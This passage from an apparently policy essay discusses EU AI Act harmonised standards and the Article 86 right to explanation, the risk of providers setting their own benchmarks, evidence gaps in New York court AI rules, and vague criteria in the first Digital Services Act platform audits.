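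The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on transparency towards deployers. Once the EU officially lists such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. That presumption does not cover Article 86, so following the standard would not by itself satisfy an applicant's right to an explanation.

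Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards others use to measure their systems. If lenders helped write a standard for refusal letters, they would have an incentive to choose attributions over counterfactuals that mention postcodes.

Rules can also require evidence that nobody has produced. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules for lawyers who use AI. The rules and related guidance call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist, and rely instead on training, checklists and human review. A standard for explanations could easily have the same weakness if it required a documented review of each letter but no test of the letter against the model.

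### The first platform audits

Auditors under the Digital Services Act have to apply broad duties without agreed tests. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Yoo concludes from critiques by Holznagel (2025) and Solarova and colleagues (2026) that a formal audit report can be weak when nobody has properly specified the criteria, the relevant evidence or the tests for systemic risk.

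For example, a platform must diligently assess whether its services create risks to fundamental rights. An auditor can confirm that the platform wrote an assessment and that managers approved it, but it is much harder to say how good the assessment has to be. Two auditors could disagree about the same document without either making an obvious mistake. The audit claim for the lender, by contrast, fails if more than 1 decision in 100 changes.

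Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap. Yoo also cites research showing that platforms' restrictions on data access create blind spots for auditors even where the law requires transparency.

Some vagueness was probably unavoidable in the first round, since auditors had no earlier reports to compare with. Auditors could reduce it by stating, for each duty, what they tested, what evidence they used and what result would have led to a negative opinion. For a recommendation system, that might mean naming the groups of users compared and the largest acceptable difference in what those groups see. Platforms could still remove confidential data from the published version, and readers could still judge whether the test was demanding.
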